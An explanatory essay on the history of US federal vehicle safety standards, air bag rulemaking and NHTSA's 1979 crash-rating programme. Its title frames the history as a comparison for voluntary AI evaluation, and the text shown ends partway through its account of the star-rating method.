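# How US crash-test ratings related to federal vehicle safety mandates, and what that implies for voluntary AI evaluation

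## The 1966 safety act and the first federal standards

The United States has used three public tools to make new cars safer: binding federal standards, published crash ratings, and voluntary promises by manufacturers. All three are still in use, sometimes for the same piece of equipment. They differ in who writes the test, who runs it, and what happens to a car that fails. The order in which they arrived has recently drawn interest in debates about artificial intelligence, where some people argue that voluntary crash ratings led to legal requirements and that voluntary tests of AI models could do the same.

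A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) is a numbered minimum requirement that every new vehicle in its scope must meet before anyone may sell it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes these standards. Under a system called self-certification, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA runs compliance tests afterwards, and the government can go to court over a violation.

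A car that does badly in crash-test ratings, by contrast, can stay on sale, and any pressure on its maker comes from buyers. NHTSA has published ratings since 1979 through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, publishes its own. Each organisation designs and runs its own tests. Voluntary commitments are even looser than ratings. Manufacturers publicly promise to fit a feature or meet a test by a certain date, and no law penalises a company that fails to do so.

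### Car safety before 1966

For decades, efforts to improve road safety focused on roads and drivers. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for NHTSA, reports that manufacturers believed cars did not cause accidents, so they had to design them only for safe operation under normal conditions. The public, the highway safety movement and the courts accepted this view. Inside the companies, styling nearly always took priority over safety, managers thought that talk of safety reduced sales, and hardly any money went to safety research. Ford's experience in 1956 seemed to support the managers' belief. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, Ford advertised a car with a "Lifeguard Design", the car did not sell, and the industry then dropped safety from its sales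 pitches. However, Bunch and Kubacki found the effect of safety features on sales hard to determine and noted that some authorities disagreed with the industry.

Doctors who saw the injuries were among the first to argue that, if crashes were inevitable, car interiors should be designed to do less harm to occupants. Researchers at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo supplied some of the evidence, with studies of seat belts in rural California crashes (1960) and of injuries from padded instrument panels (1963).

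State mandates helped turn seat belts, the one safety device that many buyers knew, from an option into standard equipment before any federal standard for new cars existed. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), NHTSA's review of its own standards, dates the first factory lap belts to some 1956 Ford and Chrysler models, which offered them as an option. In 1961 Wisconsin required lap belts in the outer front seats of new cars, while New York required only anchorages where owners could attach them. About half the states had such laws by 1964, and by 1964 or 1965 the domestic manufacturers were fitting front lap belts to all new cars.

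In March 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. That November Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had worked as a consultant to the Labor Department, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He criticised the handling of General Motors' Corvair, but his wider argument was about what happens after the first impact, when occupants strike the interior of their own car. He told the senators in February 1966 that a crashworthy vehicle would protect people even when they drove badly. General Motors had meanwhile hired private investigators to find material that would discredit him. After the press reported this, the company's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing in March.

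President Johnson had sent his own proposals to Congress on March 2, citing 50,000 highway deaths a year. The Senate passed a strengthened vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, the House agreed to the final text by 365 to 0, and Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966. Weingroff's account of these months centers on a book, a corporate scandal and the death toll, and does not mention published crash scores for individual models.

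### What Congress enacted

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to establish safety standards for new vehicles through a new agency. The agency moved to the Department of Transportation in 1967 and became NHTSA at the end of 1970. Its first head, the physician William Haddon, oversaw the first federal standards and left in February 1969 to become president of IIHS, the insurers' research body.

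Congress required each standard to be "practicable", to "meet the need for motor vehicle safety", and to "be stated in objective terms". On practicability, the Secretary had to consider whether a standard was reasonable and appropriate for the type of vehicle. The safety need covered unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and unreasonable risk of death or injury once an accident happens. The second part put Nader's argument into law. The safety need did not cover the cost of vehicle damage, so Congress had to pass a separate statute in 1972 before the agency could regulate bumpers to save owners money. Objectivity matters most for self-certification, because a company that must certify its own cars has to know beforehand what measured result counts as a pass.

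The agency had to follow the ordinary procedures for federal rulemaking, and a standard would normally take effect between 180 days and one year after the order. Anyone the order would harm had 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals. Once a federal standard was in force, no state could keep a different one for the same aspect of performance, although federal, state and local governments could set stricter requirements for vehicles they bought for their own use.

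Once a standard took effect, it was illegal to make for sale, sell or import a new vehicle that did not meet it. The manufacturer had to attach a permanent label certifying that the vehicle met all applicable standards, and issuing a certificate that the company had reason to know was false was itself a violation. Federal officers could enter factories and inspect records. The fines were modest, at up to $1,000 per vehicle and no more than $400,000 for any related series of violations. For a run of 100,000 cars, the maximum came to $4 per car. Other remedies were stronger. A court could stop sales altogether, and a manufacturer whose faulty cars were still with dealers had to buy them back or pay to correct them. Meeting a standard also did not protect a company from lawsuits under the common law.

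The Act also created an early form of the modern recall for cars already on the road. A manufacturer that found a safety defect had to notify the first purchaser by certified mail, describing the defect, the risk and how to repair it. The Secretary could order such a letter after finding a defect or a failure to meet a standard. The Act did not require anyone to repair the car for free. In its May 1973 report on the *Motor Vehicle Defect Remedy Act* (1973), the Senate Committee on Commerce was still recommending an amendment to require free repairs.

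### Where the first standards came from

Congress gave the new agency little discretion over its first standards. Section 103(h) of the Act required it to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards" by January 31, 1967, less than five months after the signing. New and revised standards were to follow a year later. Carter (1972), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a law firm, recalled that the agency asked for suggestions on October 8, 1966, published proposals on December 3, and published the final rules on February 3, 1967.

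Most of the text of the first federal standards came from rules the government had written for its own car purchases. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings on car safety in 1956 that eventually led to *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which required cars bought for federal use to meet passenger safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, had to write the standards. Its first document, *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles*, was dated June 30, 1965, and further specifications in the same series followed. A manufacturer could ignore them if it was willing to lose federal orders. The other large source was the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), whose recommended practices were voluntary. The manufacturers' trade association also sent the agency a list of standards that its members could meet with existing technology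 and plants.

Bunch and Kubacki traced the origin of each of the 22 first passenger-car standards:

| Main source | Subjects | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| GSA purchase specifications | Control location, shift-lever sequence, wipers, hydraulic brakes, reflecting surfaces, tyres, tyre selection, mirrors, interior impact, steering-column impact, steering-column displacement, door latches, seat anchorages, belt anchorages, fuel tanks | 15 |
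| GSA and SAE combined | Lighting | 1 |
| SAE standards | Defrosting, brake hoses | 2 |
| American Standards Association code | Window glass | 1 |
| Department of Commerce regulations | Seat belt assemblies | 1 |
| Manufacturers' current practice | Seat belt installation | 1 |
| No supporting research | Wheel nuts, wheel discs and hub caps | 1 |

Much of the content of the first federal standards began as voluntary engineering practice, and some of it was a condition of government purchase before it became law. Kahane traced the head-impact test for instrument panels to an SAE practice of June 1965, and Carter traced another paragraph of the same interior-impact standard to a GSA specification. Kahane also names an SAE practice as the starting point for the federal seat belt standard. The Commerce Department's belt regulations rested on a 1963 statute, which the 1966 Act repealed while keeping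 the regulations in force.

*Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, a paper by NHTSA engineers Hollowell and Hackney, gives January 1, 1968 as the date when the first standards took effect, except for the one on belt assemblies, which had been in force since March 1967. Buyers would have noticed few changes because most of the equipment was already in production. Windshields that resisted penetration had been standard since the 1966 models, and most cars apparently met the head-impact limits well before 1968. Shoulder belts were the visible exception, and most new cars gained them at about that time. The new standard required them in the outer front seats wherever a dummy wearing only a lap belt could reach the frame above the windshield.

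According to Bunch and Kubacki, the industry approved of all the first standards except the one on wheel nuts and hub caps, which banned winged projections that could injure pedestrians and cyclists. Their evidence should be discounted somewhat, because the ratings of industry opinion come from a working paper by Arch Doty, who had followed the standards for the manufacturers' association until early 1977, and because it is easier to approve of a standard ten years later than when it is introduced. The industry had sued over the original interior-impact standard, and the agency then rewrote it together with the industry. Ford told the agency in January 1967 that it supported the purpose of the Act but that manufacturers could not make many of the changes in the time allowed.

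A rule that the agency never issued may still have had some effect. In 1966 the agency proposed force limits for the middle and lower parts of the instrument panel, but it left them out of the final standard. It tried again in 1970 with a proposed knee-impact test, which it also did not adopt. Manufacturers softened and reshaped those parts of the panel anyway in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Kahane thinks the repeated proposals may have influenced them, though company researchers had reached similar ideas about panel design on their own.

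The government's purchasing requirements for its own cars did not stay ahead of the general standards. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged GSA to "again undertake" advanced specifications for federal cars, so that regulators could learn from vehicles built to stricter specifications before requiring the same of all manufacturers.

### The steering column, from first sale to requirement

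The steering column of the early 1960s was essentially a rigid pole fixed to the car's front structure. In a frontal crash, the driver flew forward into it while the collapsing front end pushed it back and upwards. Kahane calls the steering assembly by far the most common source of fatal or serious injury to drivers in such crashes. Researchers, mainly at Cornell, had pointed to an energy-absorbing column as one of the most promising remedies. By the time of the federal standard, manufacturers had spent more than eight years on the problem, chiefly at General Motors' Saginaw Steering Division.

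The new steering column consisted of tubes that slid into one another. One section, in the engine compartment, shortened as the front of the car crushed, so that the steering wheel did not move backwards. Another, on the driver's side, contained a device such as crushable mesh that collapsed at a controlled force under the driver's chest. A bracket at the instrument panel let the column move forward but resisted movement towards the driver.

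These columns went on sale in 1967 models. Kahane says General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted them to all their North American cars that year; Bunch and Kubacki say all of General Motors' vehicles had them but only some of Chrysler's. GSA's specification for the column applied to federal purchases from October 1967. The federal safety agency turned it into two standards, FMVSS 203 and 204, which took effect on January 1, 1968, little more than a year after the columns went on sale. Every 1968 passenger car had the column, including those built before that date.

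The companies had developed the column without a mandate, but they introduced it under federal pressure. The Federal Register notices that Kahane cites for the specification date from March and July 1966, before the 1967 models reached dealers, and Congress was considering the safety bill in the same months. The record does not show how many 1967 cars would have had the column without that pressure.

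Light trucks and vans give a better idea of what the law added, because the two standards did not cover them until September 1, 1981. Volkswagen's van apparently had the column in 1970 and all Jeep and General Motors light trucks had it in 1973, but some manufacturers waited until the effective date. Part of the delay was technical, since some full-sized vans had nearly vertical columns that could hardly pass the test. Even so, the column spread across passenger cars in two model years but took more than a decade to spread across the exempt light trucks and vans. Kahane estimates that it cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12 per cent in both groups.

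The agency found it harder to raise the minimum standards than to set them. Under FMVSS 203, a block shaped like an adult torso strikes the steering assembly at 15 mph, and the force on the block may not exceed 2,500 pounds. In 1970 the agency proposed a faster impact and a lower force limit. Every manufacturer objected, arguing that no data supported the change, and the agency dropped the proposal.

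### What a crash test is

A full crash test uses the whole car, whereas firing a block at a steering column tests only one component. In the basic frontal test, engineers run a car into a fixed, rigid barrier at a set speed, with dummies in the front seats to record what a human body would have undergone. Instruments in the dummies measure the acceleration of the head, the deceleration of the chest, and the compression load on each upper leg. A formula converts the head measurements into a single number called the Head Injury Criterion. A compliance test checks these readings against legal limits to determine whether the car passes, while a rating uses them to compare cars with one another.

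NHTSA ran its frontal compliance tests for occupant protection at 30 mph and its rating tests at 35 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a rating crash at about 17% higher speed involved about 36% more energy ((35/30)² ≈ 1.36).

In 1968 the federal standards used the barrier crash test more narrowly than they later did. *Engineering to Meet Federal Vehicle Safety Standards* (MacDonald, 1968) listed the 30 mph barrier crash among the new engineering tasks, along with the limit on how far the steering column could move backwards. FMVSS 204 sets that limit at five inches in a 30 mph crash. The federal standard on occupant protection did not include a barrier test until January 1972. At that point, ordinary belts had to survive the crash intact, and the limits on dummy readings applied only to cars with optional automatic systems such as air bags.

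The 1966 Act required the Secretary to prescribe a system of consumer quality grades for tyres within two years, but it required nothing comparable for whole cars. The government gained binding authority over how cars protect people in a crash in September 1966 and published its first crash ratings 13 years later, in 1979.

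## Frontal crashes: the air bag mandate and the 1979 rating programme

When NHTSA published its first crash ratings in 1979, it had already spent ten years trying to write a binding rule for the same kind of crash. The rule was FMVSS 208, the standard on occupant protection. Its first version, in 1967, required seat belts, but too few people wore them, so the agency turned to "passive restraints", meaning equipment that protects occupants without any action on their part. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices, in which the government imposed the requirement, amended it, withdrew it, imposed it again and withdrew it again. The official who started the ratings described them as a way around this deadlock.

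### The first passive-restraint rules

Two devices could do the job. An automatic belt hangs from the door or runs on a motorised track, and wraps around the occupant without being buckled. An air bag inflates when a sensor detects a hard frontal impact. Kahane explains that in a 30 mph barrier crash, the occupants stay in their seats for about the first 50 milliseconds while the front of the car crushes, and the bag has to be full before they move forward. Bags built between 1985 and 1997 often deployed at 200 mph or more, a speed that later proved dangerous for children.

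NHTSA's first notice, in July 1969, bore the title "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems" and aimed to have air bags in new vehicles by January 1972. Manufacturers argued that the standard was an air bag requirement in all but name, because no other device could meet its injury limits. Judge John Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, found nothing in the record to contradict them. NHTSA made explicit provision for automatic belts in 1971. The deadline kept moving:

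| Date | Action | Deadline for passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | First notice | January 1972 |
| May 1970 | Formal proposal | January 1973 |
| November 1970 | First final rule | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all |
| March 1971 | Rule reissued | August 1973 |
| February 1972 | Ignition interlock allowed for two years | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Extension | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Suspension | None |
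| 1977 | New rule | Large cars in model year 1982, all cars by 1984 |
| April 1981 | Delay for large cars | September 1982 |
| October 1981 | Rescission | None |
| July 1984 | New rule | Phase-in from September 1986, all cars by September 1989 |

The February 1972 version gave manufacturers three choices for cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. They could provide complete passive protection, which covered a 30 mph head-on crash into a barrier, an angled crash, a side impact at 20 mph and a rollover at 30 mph. They could protect only the front seats passively, and only in the head-on crash, with lap belts elsewhere. Or they could fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. Cars built after August 1975 had to provide complete passive protection.

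### *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and the Automobile Importers of America challenged the standard in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. In 1972 the court ruled against them on the main question, holding that substantial evidence supported NHTSA's decision to require passive restraints.

They won their challenge to the test dummy. The 1966 Act required standards to be stated in objective terms, and the injury limits in FMVSS 208 applied to readings from instruments inside a dummy. If two dummies built to the same specification gave different readings in identical crashes, the same car could pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's. Peck recorded NHTSA's acknowledgement that its dummy specifications were inadequate and that differences between dummies could jeopardise a vehicle's results. As a stopgap, the agency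 had promised not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer whose own properly run test showed a pass, provided that the dummies could account for the difference.

That was not enough for the court. The Sixth Circuit later ruled on a related petition from Ford and repeated that the dummy, defined in an SAE recommended practice, was not objective. The paragraph of the standard that relied on it was therefore invalid, and NHTSA had to specify a better dummy. In a letter to Senator Warren Magnuson, NHTSA said the dummy was the main focus of its work on the standard after the ruling.

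The decision allowed the agency to require passive restraints in principle but left it without a lawful way to test them. NHTSA's later ratings also used dummies but did not have to meet the same legal condition, because cars were not required to pass.

### Air bags on sale, then withdrawn

Manufacturers had meanwhile put a few cars with air bags on the road. Kahane lists 831 Mercury Montereys from model year 1972, with a bag for the front passenger only, and 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas from 1973, with bags for the driver and front passenger. Company staff drove these cars or corporate fleets leased them. General Motors then offered air bags to the public as an option on full-sized Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles, and sold 10,281 cars with them in model years 1974 and 1975. From model year 1976 to 1983, no manufacturer offered an air bag on any new car.

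Ten thousand sales in two years was a poor result, but it is weak evidence of what buyers of ordinary cars would have chosen. Automatic belts sold better. Volkswagen included them in a popular option package on the Rabbit from 1975 and had sold about 350,000 cars with them by 1980. General Motors sold about 21,000 Chevettes with automatic belts between model years 1978 and 1980, and Toyota made motorised belts standard on the Cressida in 1981.

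The interlock did the most political damage. Most manufacturers chose it to meet the interim rule, and drivers disliked it so much that Congress amended the Act in 1974. The amendment barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or continuous belt buzzer, or accepting either as a means of compliance. It also let the two houses of Congress veto any future occupant-protection standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than belts.

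This episode shaped the next decision. The Department of Transportation (1976) announced in June 1976 that Secretary William Coleman would hold a public hearing on occupant restraints in August, and proposed keeping the existing options for another year. In December, Coleman suspended the passive requirement indefinitely. He found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but expected widespread public resistance. Instead of a mandate, he proposed a demonstration project of up to 500,000 cars to let the public get used to the equipment first.

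Brock Adams, who succeeded him within weeks, thought the demonstration was unnecessary. His 1977 rule required passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by 1984, and let manufacturers choose between air bags and automatic belts. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1979, and Congress did not use its veto.

### The 1981 rescission and *State Farm*

In February 1981, a month into the Reagan administration, Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rule, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA rescinded it in October, arguing that the industry's plans had changed. In 1977 the agency had expected 60 per cent of new cars to have air bags and 40 per cent to have automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and most of these belts would have a buckle that the owner could undo once and leave undone.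 The requirement would cost about $1 billion and might hardly increase belt use. NHTSA also feared that the public would see the rule as an example of useless regulation.

State Farm, a large car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had made a basic error. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required air bags, but it had not written even one sentence about that option. The manufacturers' lawyers offered reasons against an air-bag-only rule, such as the difficulty of fitting bags in small cars, but Justice White refused to consider arguments that the agency itself had not made.

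The justices split five to four over the belts. The available evidence came from drivers who had bought cars with automatic belts:

| Cars | Belt use with manual belts | Belt use with automatic belts |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 31% | 70% |

NHTSA discounted these figures because the buyers were not typical and because the cars had an interlock that discouraged people from detaching the belt. The first objection was fair, but the second does not fit the 1980 Chevettes, on which General Motors had dropped the interlock with almost no loss of belt use. The majority let the agency interpret the surveys but faulted it for ignoring people's inertia. Someone who forgets to buckle an ordinary belt rides without one, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it. The majority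 also thought NHTSA had dismissed non-detachable belts without analysing them. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a change of president was a perfectly reasonable ground for reassessing a rule.

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA rather than ordering passive restraints, and the agency could still abandon the requirement if it gave proper reasons. In a footnote on the purpose of the 1966 Act, White quoted the Senate committee's view at the time: "The promotion of motor vehicle safety through voluntary standards has largely failed."

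### From the 1984 rule to the 1991 statute

Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule in July 1984. As the Justice Department later summarised it for the Supreme Court, the rule required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began on September 1, 1986. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed belt-use laws that met federal criteria by April 1, 1989.

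The clause gave manufacturers a strong reason to campaign for belt laws, and they did so alongside NHTSA through the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety. New York's law came first, in December 1984. Between 1984 and 1987, belt laws took effect in 29 states, including the ten most populous. Over the same period, the share of drivers wearing belts in NHTSA's survey of 19 cities rose from 14 to 42 per cent. But the condition for cancelling the rule was never met, so the phase-in went ahead.

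Manufacturers mostly complied by installing automatic belts, as NHTSA had predicted in 1981. Of the model year 1987 cars with automatic protection, 91 per cent had automatic belts and 9 per cent had air bags. An IIHS survey of parked cars that year partly supported both sides in *State Farm*. Owners had unbuckled more than 99 per cent of the automatic lap-and-shoulder belts and were using them as ordinary belts, if at all. But more than 95 per cent of the simpler automatic shoulder belts were still connected.

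Those shoulder belts also protected people less well than ordinary belts. NHTSA later estimated that they cut the risk of death by 32 per cent, against 45 per cent for an ordinary lap-and-shoulder belt, partly because many people did not fasten the separate lap belt. Whether they saved more lives overall therefore depended on how many people would have worn an ordinary belt. In 1991, surveys found at least 91 per cent use of motorised shoulder belts and 56 per cent use of manual belts, which implies average reductions in risk of roughly 29 and 25 per cent (0.91 × 32 and 0.56 × 45). By 1994 use stood at 78 and 69 per cent, which implies reductions of 25 per cent for the motorised belt and 31 per cent for the manual one. The surveys used different samples, so the figures are rough, but state belt laws had removed much of the original case for automatic belts. Manufacturers sold 31 million cars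 with automatic belts before the type disappeared.

Air bags quickly overtook automatic belts. NHTSA helped by letting any car with a driver's air bag keep an ordinary belt on the passenger side until August 1993. Chrysler committed in mid-1988 to replacing automatic belts with air bags, and by 1990 or 1991 every domestic manufacturer had made driver's air bags standard on some of its best-selling models. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) attributes the shift to customers who believed that air bags were safer. Albaum had served on the IIHS board for 18 years and worked for an insurer that campaigned for the mandate, and he makes no claim to neutrality. The sales figures fit his explanation, but the passenger-side exemption had also given manufacturers a reason to choose air bags.

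Congress then removed the choice. The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 directed NHTSA to require air bags for the driver and front passenger, and the agency wrote this into FMVSS 208 in 1993. For cars, the requirement took full effect in model year 1998. Manufacturers got there early:

| Model year | New cars with air bags on both sides |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 5% |
| 1993 | 14% |
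| 1994 | 58% |
| 1995 | 90% |
| 1997 | 100% |

Air bags are not a clear case of voluntary adoption, although every new car had both bags a year before the law required them. By 1987 manufacturers had to fit some form of automatic protection in a growing share of their cars, so customers were choosing between air bags and automatic belts. After 1991 manufacturers also knew that a mandate for both bags was coming. In the eight model years before 1984, when no passive requirement was in force, buyers could not get an air bag. Mercedes was an early exception, with driver's bags on some 1985 models and all its 1986 cars. The federal government also bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with air bags, another case of purchasing ahead of regulation. It is not known how many cars would have had air bags without the 1984 rule.

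Air bags saved far fewer lives than their supporters had promised. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that an air bag would cut an unbelted occupant's risk of death by 40 per cent. Air bags had protected dummies in 35 mph barrier tests, so the analysts assumed that they would prevent almost all deaths in real frontal crashes up to that severity. In 1984 two NHTSA analysts reviewed about 800 deaths and concluded that an air bag would probably not have helped in at least 72 per cent of them. People had struck the side of the car, been thrown out, or died in wrecks that left no space to survive in. The agency halved its estimate to 20 per cent. Crash records later showed a reduction of about 12 per cent for drivers, or 29 per cent in purely frontal crashes. That is still a large benefit, but the 1977 estimate shows that a good result in one crash test can badly mislead analysts who assume that real crashes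 will resemble it.

### Why the ratings used 35 mph

Congress created the legal basis for ratings in 1972, in the middle of this dispute. Title II of the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act called for consumer information on how well cars protect their occupants. The same Act gave the agency power over bumpers. Kahane dates the Act to 1973, but *Highway Safety* (1995), a review of federal crash tests by GAO, the congressional audit office, gives 1972. The Act's number, Public Law 92-513, confirms the earlier year because the 92nd Congress sat in 1971 and 1972. NHTSA did not produce crash ratings under the Act until the end of the decade.

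The ratings also have two start dates. NHTSA set up NCAP and started testing in 1978, and it released the first results to the public in spring 1979. Kahane's report gives both years, dating the start of NCAP to 1978, with tests of model year 1979 cars, and the consumer information to 1979.

Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, has explained why the agency published crash-test results instead of setting a stricter standard. Her account is a participant's recollection from four decades later, and she is proud of the programme. She wanted to push manufacturers beyond the 30 mph test in FMVSS 208, but the air bag rule had only just come out, in July 1977, after ten years of controversy, and reopening it to raise the speed was politically impossible. One of her engineers, Jim Hackney, and his superior, Ken Digges, suggested that NHTSA crash cars at 35 mph and release the results.

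Claybrook also recalls that in spring 1978 Pete Estes, the president of General Motors, told her his company checked compliance with the 30 mph standards at only 31 mph. She had assumed a margin of four or five miles per hour, to allow for variation between cars off the same production line. A test at 31 mph involves about 7 per cent more energy than one at 30 mph ((31/30)² ≈ 1.07), while a test at 35 mph involves 36 per cent more.

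Before settling on the speed, NHTSA crashed three Chevrolet Citations, a new model that its engineers considered one of the safest on the market. At 48 mph, with more than two and a half times the energy of the 30 mph test, the passenger compartment was badly distorted and the driver dummy's Head Injury Criterion reached 4,167, against a limit of 1,000. At 40 mph the criterion was 1,039 and the fuel system failed. At 35 mph the car passed, with a score of 845. Nearly every car would have failed at a higher speed, and the results would have been little help to buyers choosing between them.

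The programme had no budget of its own at first. Claybrook says she redirected money meant for enforcing the standards and ran all the enforcement crashes at 35 mph. Passing at 35 mph also showed that a car complied at the required 30 mph, so one test served for both rating and enforcement. If a car failed at 35 mph, NHTSA crashed a second one at 30 mph to find out whether it was legal. The first ratings were a by-product of the mandatory standards, because they relied on laboratories, dummies and staff already funded for enforcement.

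The ratings also used FMVSS 208's limits on head injury, chest deceleration and upper-leg load, but with the dummies in lap-and-shoulder belts. In 1979 those limits applied by law only to cars with automatic protection, and nearly all cars had ordinary belts. The programme was therefore publicly judging most manufacturers' cars against limits that the law did not require them to meet at any speed.

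Fewer than a quarter of the model year 1979 cars met the limits at 35 mph. Across the first four years, the average head injury figure was 1,052, just over the limit, and the average chest deceleration was 54.9 g, under the limit of 60. The early tests also put a dummy the size of a six-year-old in the back seat with only a lap belt. In all 12 cars that produced usable readings, the dummy's head injury figure was far above the limit. NHTSA's published studies of the tests in the 1980s and 1990s covered only the front seats, so manufacturers faced no comparable public pressure over the back seats.

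### Manufacturers' reactions and *The Car Book*

According to Claybrook, Japanese manufacturers were the first to take the results seriously. Their small cars were selling well in the United States because they used little fuel, but did worse in the crashes than small American cars. At a safety conference in Paris in 1978, she warned the companies that NHTSA would publish results by make and model. When NHTSA published them the next spring, the companies' representatives came to the press conference with statements about the improvements they were making.

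American executives doubted that any of this would affect sales. Moveable's *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, which draws on interviews with Claybrook and her colleague Jack Gillis, describes how Gillis visited a Ford vice-president in the summer of 1980. The executive told him that safety did not sell and cited Ford's failed 1950s campaign, which had put the industry off the subject before 1966. Gillis ran his own focus groups and concluded that people cared about safety but ignored it when choosing a car because they believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe. NHTSA was also receiving about 200,000 letters a year from people who wanted safety information, which suggests that the public was interested, although writing a letter takes much less commitment than paying for a safer car.

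Gillis turned the engineers' data into *The Car Book*, a free booklet that rated each tested car as a pass or a fail, and most failed. Claybrook wanted it published before January 1981 in case Carter lost the election. She offered it on Phil Donahue's national television show, and by her count 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. Leaders of the American car industry complained to the Secretary of Transportation, who called her in to explain. She replied that the crash data were already public and that the booklet only made them easy to understand.

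After Carter lost, Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, stopped publication, even though Gillis had proposed charging two dollars a copy to cover the cost. NHTSA kept crashing cars at 35 mph but no longer made the results easy to find. The results were still public records, so Gillis collected them, left the agency and published the next edition himself. He and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, have continued the series since.

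Raymond Peck's agency withdrew both the air bag rule and *The Car Book*. Withdrawing the rule required a formal rulemaking with public comments and written reasons, and the insurers got the withdrawal overturned in court because the reasons were poor. The booklet had no such protection, and survived because the data were public and one former official was willing to risk his job over them.

### How the 35 mph test became law

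The mandatory test stayed at 30 mph for another generation. When NHTSA prepared the 1984 rule, it considered adopting the rating programme's test procedures and reconsidered the impact speed, but kept it at 30 mph. GAO found that by the early 1990s, results in the 30 mph compliance tests clustered far below the legal limits, and nearly all cars also met the head and chest limits in the 35 mph rating tests. It attributed much of the improvement at 35 mph to air bags, so some of what looks like a response to ratings came from the air bag mandate.

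Deaths caused by air bags prompted the change in the law. A bag that opens at 200 mph can kill someone very close to it, such as a baby in a rear-facing seat or an unbelted child thrown forward by hard braking. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that air bags killed 191 children in relatively minor crashes, 29 of them infants in rear-facing seats. In March 1997 the agency let manufacturers replace the barrier crash with a sled test, which simulated a gentler deceleration and made less forceful bags possible. In 1998 Congress required a rule on advanced air bags that would protect people of different sizes, belted and unbelted, with less risk to children.

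The resulting 2000 rule rewrote the tests in FMVSS 208. According to a later NHTSA notice, it replaced the sled test for unbelted occupants with a rigid-barrier crash and added dummies of different sizes. It also raised the speed of the belted test with the average-sized male dummy from 30 to 35 mph, the speed NCAP had used since it began. The rule phased in advanced air bags between September 2003 and September 2006, and the 35 mph test between September 2007 and September 2010.

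The rating test came 21 years before the rule that adopted its 35 mph speed, 28 years before the first cars had to meet it and 31 years before all new cars did. The ratings had shown that cars could pass at 35 mph, which made the higher speed easier to adopt. But the injury limits had been in FMVSS 208 all along, and Congress acted because air bags were killing children. By the time the 35 mph test became compulsory, nearly all new cars had been meeting its head and chest limits for more than a decade.

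## What the ratings measured and whether they changed cars

For the first 14 years of NCAP, NHTSA published the dummies' head, chest and leg readings in nearly raw form, with a disclaimer that readers should compare only vehicles within 500 pounds of each other. Critics said the numbers confused buyers, and the Senate Appropriations Committee took up the matter for fiscal year 1992. NHTSA studied how people used the results, and in December 1993 it began giving cars one to five stars. The stars were easier to read, but each rating still came from one crash of one car. Its value to a buyer depended on whether a second crash would have given the same result and whether cars with more stars protected people better on the road.

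### From dummy readings to stars

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) combines how hard the dummy's head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds. Analysts use the interval of up to 36 milliseconds that gives the highest score. An average of 60 g over 36 milliseconds produces a HIC of about 1,004, just above the limit of 1,000 in FMVSS 208. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same interval makes the score 5.7 times as high. The chest figure is the peak acceleration over 3 milliseconds. Its legal limit is 60 g, a level that researchers associate with four or more broken ribs.

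The star system turned each reading into a probability of serious injury and then combined the two. GAO gives the formulas:

Head risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

Chest risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

Combined risk = head risk + chest risk − (head risk × chest risk)

The third formula gives the chance of at least one of the two injuries, assuming that they occur independently. The combined risk determined the rating:

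| Combined risk of serious injury | Stars |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 5 |
| Over 10% to 20% | 4 |
| Over 20% to 35% | 3 |
| Over 35% to 45% | 2 |
| Over 45% | 1 |

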